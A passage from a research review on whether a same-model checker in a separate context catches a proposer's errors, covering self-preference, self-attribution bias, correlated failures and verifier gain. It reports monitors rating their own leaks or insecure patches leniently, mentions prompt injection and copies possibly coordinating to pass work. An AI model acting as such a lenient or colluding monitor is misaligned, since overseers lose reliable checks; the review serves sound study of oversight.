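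If familiarity causes self-preference, the bias can persist even when the output is anonymous, because the words are unchanged and the same weights still assign them high probability. A sealed context cannot help either, because the checker has to see the output. In the example, the patch might handle dates the way the model usually does, and a checker with the same weights may judge it to be ordinary, competent code.

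In most of this research, judges choose between two texts, but a checker usually receives only one. Panickssery and colleagues also had the models rate single summaries from one to five. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, but Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from every source.

### Whether self-preference is a mistake

A model may prefer its own text because the text is better. This can't be tested with news summaries, because readers disagree about which summary is best. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and saw every pair in both orders. Models that solved more of the tasks also judged answers more accurately, and they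 were usually right when they chose their own. In mathematics, when exactly one answer in a pair was right and the largest Qwen judge chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time.

But when this judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. The two results are compatible because the judge's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 comparisons and it chooses that answer in all 960. If it also chooses its own answer in 34 of the other 40, those choices are still correct 96.6% of the time overall. The 86% and 73% figures are the ones that correspond to a checker's miss rate.

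Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favoured their wrong answers more often than weaker models did, although they gave fewer wrong answers. This was clearest in mathematics and on the knowledge questions. Having the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced this bias.

These results don't show whether it matters that the judge wrote the answer. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. On questions where the judge had given an inferior answer, they measured how likely it was to vote for that answer over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with an inferior answer from another model in place of the judge's. Only the difference between the two probabilities is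 evidence that the judge favours itself.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the difference was 10.4% of the self-preference that the usual method measures. On the knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, just 0.3 points above the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. Some self-preference remained with the control in place. The largest Qwen judge gave its own wrong answers to the knowledge questions an average probability of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points above the control, but this result is based on only 50 questions. With the control, reasoning before the verdict also no longer helped consistently, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

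A checker may accept a wrong patch because it can't detect the error or because it favours its own model's work. The patch gets through either way, but the cause affects how to test the checker. If authorship has little effect, another model's errors on the same questions could give a fair estimate of the checker's miss rate, while errors planted in easier questions would not. The control is limited because it uses questions that at least one other model also got wrong. Some of these may be hard for every model, in which case the judge's poor verdicts are not due to its weights alone.

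In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured judges' bias towards their own answers by comparing answers of equal quality. Two models that were not among the judges scored answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Among 20 newer models, the more capable ones were often no less biased towards themselves, and some were more biased. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The pairing is less exact than the 0.25-point limit suggests, because the two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, about twice that limit. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the decisions about whether paired answers were equal in quality.

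Because two copies of a model have the same weights, they might also share motives. Training that rewards plausible output could give both copies the same incentive to let plausible errors pass. They might also, in principle, deliberately coordinate to get work approved.

### A specification that both calls misread

Two attempts can also fail together, even without shared weights, because both start from the same faulty or difficult specification. Knight and Leveson demonstrated joint failures among human programmers in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts their experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile by testing 15 conditions, many of them geometric. All 27 versions passed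 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents and the original specification. They had 23 models, spread across five agent systems, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers also took majority votes within every possible group of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs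 and a majority vote failed on 131.

Voting removed about two thirds of the failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average majority vote would have failed less than once in the million inputs. More than two thirds of the votes never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that most of the failing votes included at least two programs with the same mistake.

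The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the 15 conditions require. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, and the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. The mistake came from the difficulty of the concept rather than any obvious ambiguity in the specification, and it appeared across languages and most of the agent systems.

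Another pair of conditions does contain an ambiguity. The specification leaves open whether to measure an angle on the inside or to allow the larger angle on the other side. The two readings give the same results in exact arithmetic, but the program has to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, which makes the results differ in borderline cases. The failing programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro used one reading, and the reference program that marked the answers used the other. Although the ambiguity came from the input, a model's weights can lead it to choose the same reading on every attempt, so identical copies may be especially likely to share a misreading.

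Neither experiment isolates the effect of identical weights. Knight and Leveson studied human programmers, who shared a specification and some of their education. Ron and colleagues compared mostly different models, and when one model wrote several programs, each was in a different language.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and drew five samples for each combination. Contest problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, so ambiguity is an unlikely cause of joint failures. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the researchers simulated majority votes and compared how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have done so if the programs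 failed independently.

| How the three programs in a vote were chosen | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All written with the same style of prompt | 41% |
| Written with at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Each of the twelve models gained more when combined with other models than with more samples of itself. Adding more samples did not close the gap. With five programs per vote, same-model groups achieved 24% of the possible gain and mixed groups 44%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made little difference. Programs from the same model also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

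Part of the gap between these figures and 100% has causes other than shared weights or shared training. The researchers' estimate of the possible gain assumes that all tests for a problem are equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that separate attempts fail together more often when difficulty varies. The 17-point difference between same-model and mixed groups is therefore better evidence about the effect of shared weights than either figure alone. The researchers did not test the largest frontier systems, and contest problems are much smaller than most commercial software.

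Counting joint failures can also understate how much two programs have in common, because they can fail for the same reason without failing on the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged.

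All of these experiments compare programs with programs, so they measure whether two proposers make the same mistake. The findings apply in much the same way to a checker that writes its own solution and compares the results. But a checker that only reads the finished program may still notice a mistake, such as a wrong circle, that it would have made itself.

A sealed context cannot remove an ambiguity in the specification, because the checker still needs to read the specification. Sion and April propose having the checker write its first checks before it sees the program, but this cannot remove the ambiguity either. The checker could instead list the possible readings and ask the user to choose, which would add information that neither call had.

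### Documents that mislead both calls

A document can be clear and still be wrong. Suppose that the project folder contains the manual for an old version of the date library, in which a range included its last day. The proposer follows the manual and writes the faulty patch. A checker with a sealed context looks up the rule in the same manual and accepts the patch, perhaps quoting the page. The quotation makes its verdict more persuasive without making it more likely to be right. A checker with different weights could easily do the same, since it would read the same page. (A later section describes an experiment with stale sources.)

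Text can also mislead without stating a false fact about the task. A comment in the code may claim that an auditor has already approved the function. An attacker may put instructions for language models in a web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. If the proposer and the checker both read the text, it can influence both, and the checker may approve what the attacker induced the proposer to write.

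A sealed context helps here only as far as it leaves the text out. The designer can remove a web page that the checker does not need, but not a comment inside the patch, which is part of the output under review. The old manual is harder to deal with, because a checker without a manual has to rely on its weights, which may contain the same outdated rule. Giving the checker the manual for the installed version would correct the mistake, as would running the code.

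### The proposer's context

A long session leaves behind guesses, abandoned approaches and statements the proposer made before looking at the evidence. In the example, the agent might have tested the date range with a month that had no sales on its last day, found that the totals matched, and written that the range was correct. A checker that reads this statement has a reason to skip the test that would expose the fault. A sealed context leaves the statement out, so the checker can examine the date range for itself.

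Statements about who wrote a text can have a similar effect. Panickssery and colleagues repeated their comparison of news summaries with each summary labelled by source, using correct labels in some trials and swapped labels in others. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own name, even when another author had written it. The weights and the summaries were the same in both conditions, so the labels caused the reversal. However, swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either one.

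Self-preference can therefore affect a checker through cues about authorship or through familiar wording. A sealed context removes the authorship label, but the checker's weights may still favour the wording. A conversation can also indicate authorship without a label, for example when the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn. Researchers call the resulting leniency self-attribution bias, and the next section describes experiments that measure it.

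## Experiments that keep the weights and change what the checker sees

A sealed context can improve a same-model checker only if the same weights can return different verdicts on the same output. Researchers have tested whether they do by keeping the model fixed and varying what it sees when it checks, such as its own earlier turns, the original request or a prompt that assigns it a role.

### Contradictions between answering and checking

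In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8 but replied "False" to the statement that 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2024) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, the share of cases in which a model's verdict on an answer matches what it was trying to do when it produced the answer. A model that approved everything would score perfectly if it only had to confirm its own answers. In some tasks, the researchers therefore asked at random for either a right or a wrong answer, and a consistent model then had to reject the wrong ones. In other tasks, it had to pick the intended answer from two options in random order. Guessing would score 50% in both kinds of task.

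GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, averaged over five tasks. It reached 95% on trivia questions, but only 62% on a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total.

Those models are long out of date, but the result still shows that equal weights do not force equal verdicts. It does not establish that self-checking works, because the contradictions include rejections of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Acting on ChatGPT's rejection of 7 + 8 = 15, for example, would have made a correct system worse.

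To reduce such contradictions, Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on cases where it had agreed with itself. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate. But such training could make self-checking less effective, because a checker that nearly always agrees with the proposer can rarely catch an error.

Checking can also be easier than producing the work. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages that a verifier can have over a generator with the same weights. It can focus on a few claims in finished work. If it receives several attempts at the same task, it can investigate where they differ, which no single attempt would have revealed. It can also follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures, which may include requirements that every attempt overlooked.

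*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early method that uses the first of these advantages. A model drafts an answer, plans questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. The same model performs all four steps. In the factored version, each question goes into a separate prompt without the draft, so the model cannot repeat the draft when answering. This can expose mistakes where the model failed to apply a rule it had learned, but it would probably miss mistakes caused by a wrong rule in the weights.

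### The same action in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more kindly when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They put the action in three positions:

- **Same turn:** the model writes a patch and rates it within one response.
- **Later turn:** the patch appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
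- **New context:** the patch arrives in a user's message, with no indication that the model wrote it.

The researchers tested judgements of correctness on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, using issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch, and the benchmark's tests showed whether it worked. The researchers then measured how well the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones.

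The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the model thus ranked about 1 pair wrongly in a new context and 11 in the same turn. Most of the change came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

The paper is inconsistent about which model these three numbers describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, the model that gives the ratings, but the figure's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code for comparison. If the caption is right, the numbers describe GPT-5. Either way, they compare one model's ratings of its own patches.

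In a second test, on security, Khullar and colleagues inserted code comments, written as if by a maintainer, with unsafe instructions such as running commands in an insecure way. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every approval was a miss. In one setting, with its weights unchanged, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

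Some individual ratings changed far more than the averages. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

The researchers included Claude, Gemini, Gemma and GPT models, and found the bias in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. (They give the number of models as ten but list eleven.)

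### Why the position matters

Statements about who wrote the patch had little effect on how leniently the model rated it. In new contexts, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. A given model's average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten across these three conditions. Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, found that authorship labels could reverse a judge's preference between two summaries. Their judges were older models that chose between two texts, whereas Khullar and colleagues' models rated one patch at a time.

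Position alone does not explain the bias in the correctness test either. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the researchers placed another model's patch in the monitor's earlier turn. The monitor became less reliable when it had written the patch and the patch also appeared in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues suggest that generating the patch acts as a commitment that biases later judgement, but they leave the mechanism to future work. The pattern was less clear in other tasks. In the simulated computer tasks, for instance, position changed the monitor's ratings even for actions it had not generated.

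This makes the bias easy to overlook during testing. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' patches may find that a follow-up question works as well as a new context. The same monitor can perform worse in use, when it judges patches it has just written. An on-policy test, which uses the proposer's own errors, would reveal the difference.

The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

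Khullar and colleagues caution that their prompts and datasets are simple. They did not study sessions with many turns, or sessions in which the software summarises older messages to save space. They had few cases of a model taking a seriously harmful action without being set up to do so. In the same-turn tests, they used patches from runs in which the model had not been asked for a rating, which may have made the measured effect smaller than it would be in practice.

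They regard the problem as fairly easy to avoid by moving the action and the transcript into a new context. A follow-up question in the same context takes less computation, because the system can reuse its earlier work on the conversation. But a checker given the transcript in a new context can still read the proposer's arguments. The experiments measured the effect of the action's position, so they do not establish how much those arguments would bias a checker that reads them as someone else's.

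### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated a related failure by placing an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. When the error was in the response, the model continued from there and could still correct itself. If a model corrects an error in the user's message but not in its own turn, it evidently has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

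blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. The blind spot is 0 when the error's position makes no difference and 1 when the model never corrects the error in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 99.7% of simple errors in the user's message but 42.7% of the same errors in its own turn, a blind spot of about 0.57.

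The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The table gives their average accuracy on each set of questions. The last column gives the result when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Questions and errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, with a wrong answer | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
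| School mathematics with an inserted reasoning error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with an error from a real model's solution | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding one word thus recovered most of what the models lost, without a new context. This supports Tsui's view that the models had the knowledge but did not use it. However, every case in the benchmark contains an error, so these figures do not measure whether a prompt to reconsider would also lead a model to abandon correct answers.

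Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Common collections of example answers contain almost no passages in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 5,306 examples that included such passages, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length have seen many such corrections, and their blind spot was small or even negative, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to reasoning models.

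This need not conflict with the finding that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. Tsui compared models with different training, while Khullar and colleagues gave one model different amounts of reasoning. The first task was to continue a solution until it was correct, and the second was to rate a finished patch. A model could be good at correcting itself while it works and still be lenient when it rates the result.

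Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot, because each agent receives the others' output as a message from outside. A checker in a separate context gets the same benefit even if it runs on the proposer's weights.

### Reviews in the same session and in a fresh one

The experiments above changed where an error appeared. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a situation closer to everyday practice, in which a user asks a model to review finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total, and the same model reviewed the artifacts under four conditions.

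Song scored each review by precision, the share of its findings that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that it found. F1 combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The conversation that produced the artifact | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
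| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second pass in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but that claim was based on the first of three runs. When the runs are averaged, the fresh session significantly outperformed only the second pass in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review was not significant (p = 0.26).

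The fresh session made fewer unfounded complaints than the same-session review (higher precision) but caught a slightly smaller share of the planted errors (lower recall). Recall matters more for a checker whose job is to stop errors. The fresh session did find more of the errors that Song classed as critical, 40% against 32%, but Song did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

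Even the second pass's poor result is hard to interpret. According to Song's later paper on the same experiment, the second-pass script told the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would have had reason to omit its best findings from the first pass. The low score may come partly from the instruction rather than entirely from the shared session.

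The reviews also differed in language, with the same-session ones in Korean and the fresh ones largely in English. The scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, and Song notes that this mismatch could have helped or hurt the fresh sessions. The study is a single-author preprint. Song excluded one same-session run because its records could not be verified. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review significant.

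Song also examined whether a fresh session finds different errors. Overlap is the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| Two same-session reviews | 61.8% |
| One fresh and one same-session review | 59.9% |

The errors found by a fresh review and a same-session review overlapped more than those found by two fresh reviews. If the conversation strongly influenced which errors the model found, the mixed pair should have overlapped less than two reviews of the same kind. One would expect this result if the weights largely determine which errors the model finds, but overlap also depends on how many errors each review finds, and Song did not test the differences statistically.

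### Errors that a fresh context leaves in place

If a model accepts a bad patch in the old conversation but rejects it in a new one, its weights were evidently good enough to find the fault, so something in the old conversation must have led it to accept the patch. An error that comes from the weights affects both verdicts, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. These experiments can therefore show that separation removes bias due to the conversation, but none shows that it removes errors that come from the weights.

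The AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a new context is the best evidence here for same-model checking. On those patches, the model overlooked few errors, whatever the cause. But this result depends on the test set. The failing patches may have been easy to recognise, and the models may have seen some of the official fixes during training, since SWE-bench uses public software. Tan and colleagues' checkers, which also saw only the question and the answer, did much worse on errors that a model makes consistently.

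Tsui's supplementary test on natural errors comes closer to measuring the failures that remain. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights received their own wrong answers in a user's message. They reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the main experiment, by contrast, moving inserted errors into a user's message led models to correct most of them.

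Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to correct. The experiment cannot show whether the uncorrected errors reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use it. Some of the questions were also very hard, and when Tsui left out the two hardest sets of mathematics problems, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors in the rest of that collection. A checker can also notice that an answer is wrong without being able to supply the right one, so the figures don't measure how often the models missed an error. Larger models might do much better.

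Song's experiment provides less evidence about such errors, because the 150 errors were planted rather than made by the proposer. Reviews of Song's own draft provide anecdotal evidence about natural errors. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including two serious inconsistencies between the abstract and the tables. Another focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. The first published version still attributed figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song corrected this after checking every citation against its source.

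### The price of withholding the requirements

The designer of a sealed context has to decide whether to include the original request. Leaving it out may keep the checker from interpreting the task the same way the proposer did, but then the checker cannot tell whether the work does what the user wanted.

In Song's experiment, fresh reviews scored 28.6% without the request and 23.8% with it, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). When Song withheld the request from reviewers running on three other models, their F1 changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points. Song did not test those changes for significance.

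The benchmark also favours a reviewer that hasn't seen the request. Its planted errors include wrong facts, contradictions and omissions, and a reader can notice many of these from the artifact alone. None of its five error types covers work that is sound but answers the wrong question.

A compromise is to show the checker the request but nothing the proposer said about it. *Adversarial Review* (2026) gives its reviewer the user's original request word for word, a statement of the problem, and the code changes. Copying the request verbatim prevents the proposer from rewording the task to fit its solution. It also preserves any ambiguity in the request.

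The requirements also affect how a checker turns its findings into a verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At high effort, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, but its reviews described the defect in 16 of them. The study did not determine why it accepted these patches, though it may have treated the defects as minor or outside the task. A system that reads only the word "approve" loses these findings, while a programmer who reads the review could still act on them.

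Reviewers also rejected correct patches. Of 27 such rejections, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also contained, and five to a real defect outside what the issue asked for. Only one claimed a defect that did not occur. Whether a real but unrelated defect should block a patch depends on what the user asked for, so a checker that hasn't seen the request has no good basis for deciding.

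### Hostile and expert roles

Designers also try to make a same-model checker more independent by giving it a role, such as a hostile critic or a security expert. The role is part of the context, so it can direct the model's attention or make the model quicker to object. It cannot supply a fact that the weights lack unless the prompt states it.

Asking the checker to be fair appears to do little. Khullar and colleagues presented patches in a new context and found that adding instructions to judge "objectively" or "fairly" changed the ratings only slightly.

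More specific roles may have a larger effect. Song had three models audit two small software libraries for security flaws from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings overlapped by 22.8% on average when the same model took two different roles, compared with 15.2% when two different models took the same role.

The low overlap between roles suggests that changing a model's perspective changes what it reports, but Song did not establish how many of the reported flaws were real. Song also did not compare the results with repeated runs of the same role, which would differ somewhat through random sampling alone. One of the models reported nothing about the smaller library when acting as a defender or an architect, and Song did not determine why.

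A role can also make a checker stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling right from wrong. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) added a validator to filter earlier reviewers' comments, which reduced false alarms but could also discard comments that identified important bugs. Adding more reviewers caught more of the important bugs but raised more false alarms. A team that tries a new role therefore needs to measure both false alarms and missed bugs.

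*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which hostile roles failed. Its system used many agents to search software for security flaws and assigned some of them to attack the others' claims. More than 80 agents, including the hostile reviewers, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the software responded to malformed ones. A single practical test showed that it did not exist.

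One case cannot show whether the reviewers failed because of shared weights, a persuasive report or a common misreading of the code. *Refute-or-Promote* concludes that hostile prompts are not enough on their own, and combines them with practical tests of the claims and a critic that runs on a different model.

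## Experiments that give the checker different weights

A same-model checker in a sealed context can catch many of the proposer's errors, but a checker with different weights might catch more. Researchers measure the difference by comparing same-model pairs with pairs of different models. Some measure how well one model checks another's work, and others measure how often two models fail on the same task. Several apparent disagreements about shared errors come from confusing these two measurements.

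### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, judge a checker by its *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the proposer's accuracy without it. Let p be the proposer's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its miss rate). A fraction pt of all answers is then right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is the checker's precision:

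precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Subtracting p gives

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the proposer is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. If the checker also accepts 50% of wrong answers, it accepts 54 right and 20 wrong answers out of every 100 proposed. The accepted answers are 73% right, a gain of 13 points. If the checker accepts only 20% of wrong answers, it accepts 8 wrong ones, and the accepted answers are 87% right, a gain of 27 points.

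The share of a checker's verdicts that are correct can be a misleading measure of this gain. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is also correct 90% of the time but provides no gain. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is correct only 80% of the time, but 97% of the answers it accepts are right.

t and f affect the gain only through their ratio. A checker that accepts 45% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones therefore has the same 27-point gain as one that accepts 90% and 20%. But the first checker rejects more answers, so the system needs about 3.2 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.6.

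Lu and colleagues use the gain to predict how much a system improves when it keeps sampling answers from the proposer until the checker accepts one. They tested this on all 144 pairings of twelve models, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted and actual improvements correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

The prediction fails for errors that the proposer makes every time. If a proposer always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong, retrying a wrong answer produces another wrong answer, and the system's accuracy stays at 60% however good the checker is. A system can then gain the 13 or 27 points only by leaving rejected questions unanswered or passing them to someone else.

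### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. The main comparison used the 21 models that had gone through post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. These 21 came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

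Each model checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Every check used a new prompt that presented the answer as a student's, so the differences between the three settings cannot be due to the proposer's conversation.

Checking produced the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger gains when the checker was another model from the same family, and the largest gains when the checker came from a different family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. As a model's problem-solving accuracy rose, it accepted more wrong answers from itself and its family, but slightly fewer from other families.

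To see whether similarity between models could explain this, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of twelve models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to the proposer's. Among pairs from different families, the gain was also smaller when the solutions were more similar. The results pointed in the same direction when they measured similarity by the probability that the checker assigns to the proposer's text, the kind of familiarity that Wataoka and colleagues proposed as a cause of self-preference. These results are correlations, and Lu and colleagues left the origin of the bias to future work.

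Post-training seems to widen the difference between what models gain from checking their own answers and what they gain from checking other families' answers. It improved the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. But it also made both families more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced their gains from self-checking. Their gains from checking other families' answers increased, especially for Qwen3.

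Gains also varied by task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and a logic problem called 3SAT than on factual questions. Checking that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules is much faster than solving the puzzle, but checking the answer to a factual question requires already having the fact.

Some of the cross-family pairs in the study have related weights, because the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. This probably makes the measured difference between families smaller than it would be for unrelated models.

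### Reasoning models that already check themselves

Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues propose that a reasoning model may already have checked its work while solving the problem, so a separate check mostly repeats the first. Small gains from self-checking therefore need not mean that a model favours its own answers.

To test it, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one of these appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the older families, were also the ones that benefited somewhat from checking themselves.

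This resembles the survivorship effect that Han described for chains of checks. The errors left in a reasoning model's final answer have already survived one check by the same weights, so they are harder for those weights to find. A model from another family has different weights and may catch some of them easily. On this account, self-checking works, but it raises the proposer's accuracy before anyone measures the checker's gain.

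The evidence for this account is thin. A solution can contain the word "wait" without a real check, and the four families differ in many ways besides how often they use such phrases. Familiarity and earlier checking could also both contribute. A more direct test would measure how much a separate check helps the same model with its checking during problem-solving switched on and then off.

Both explanations lead to the same advice for a team with budget for one more call. Lu and colleagues recommend using a checker whose solutions look different from the proposer's, and advise against having a strong reasoning model check itself.

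### Two agents on the same missions

Lu and colleagues changed the proposer and the checker together across hundreds of pairs. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran a narrower experiment, replacing one model in a pair and counting how often both agents failed. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. A program scored each agent against fixed rules, so no language model judged the results. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller model from the same developer (Ministral 8B), or on a model from a different developer (Google's Gemma 3 12B). Each pairing had 6,000 missions.

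| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same developer | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 74% | 131 |
| Different developer's model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79% | 107 |

If the two instances of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. Instead, both failed on 36.3%, close to the maximum possible of 37.2%, which was the second instance's total failure rate. Of the missions on which at least one instance failed, both failed on 90%. Pairing Mistral Small with Gemma lowered this overlap to 79%.

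A high overlap in failures is bad when the second agent backs up the first, but it helps when a job needs both agents to succeed. The two instances of Mistral Small both succeeded on 60% of missions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures had been independent.

The first agent passed its output to the second, so a bad handover could have caused some of the joint failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller, secondary tests in which the agents worked separately. Replacing one model in these tests lowered the overlap by 19 to 22 percentage points, about twice the drop with Gemma in the main test. In a version with three workers, the overlap was 83% when two workers used the same model and about 64% when one of them used the other developer's model.

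The three-worker version also included a control. Two of the workers ran on Mistral Small in every arm, and their overlap stayed between 83% and 85% whichever model the third worker used. None of 15 statistical comparisons showed a difference between the arms. A change in the tasks or in the provider's service is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in overlap for the other pair.

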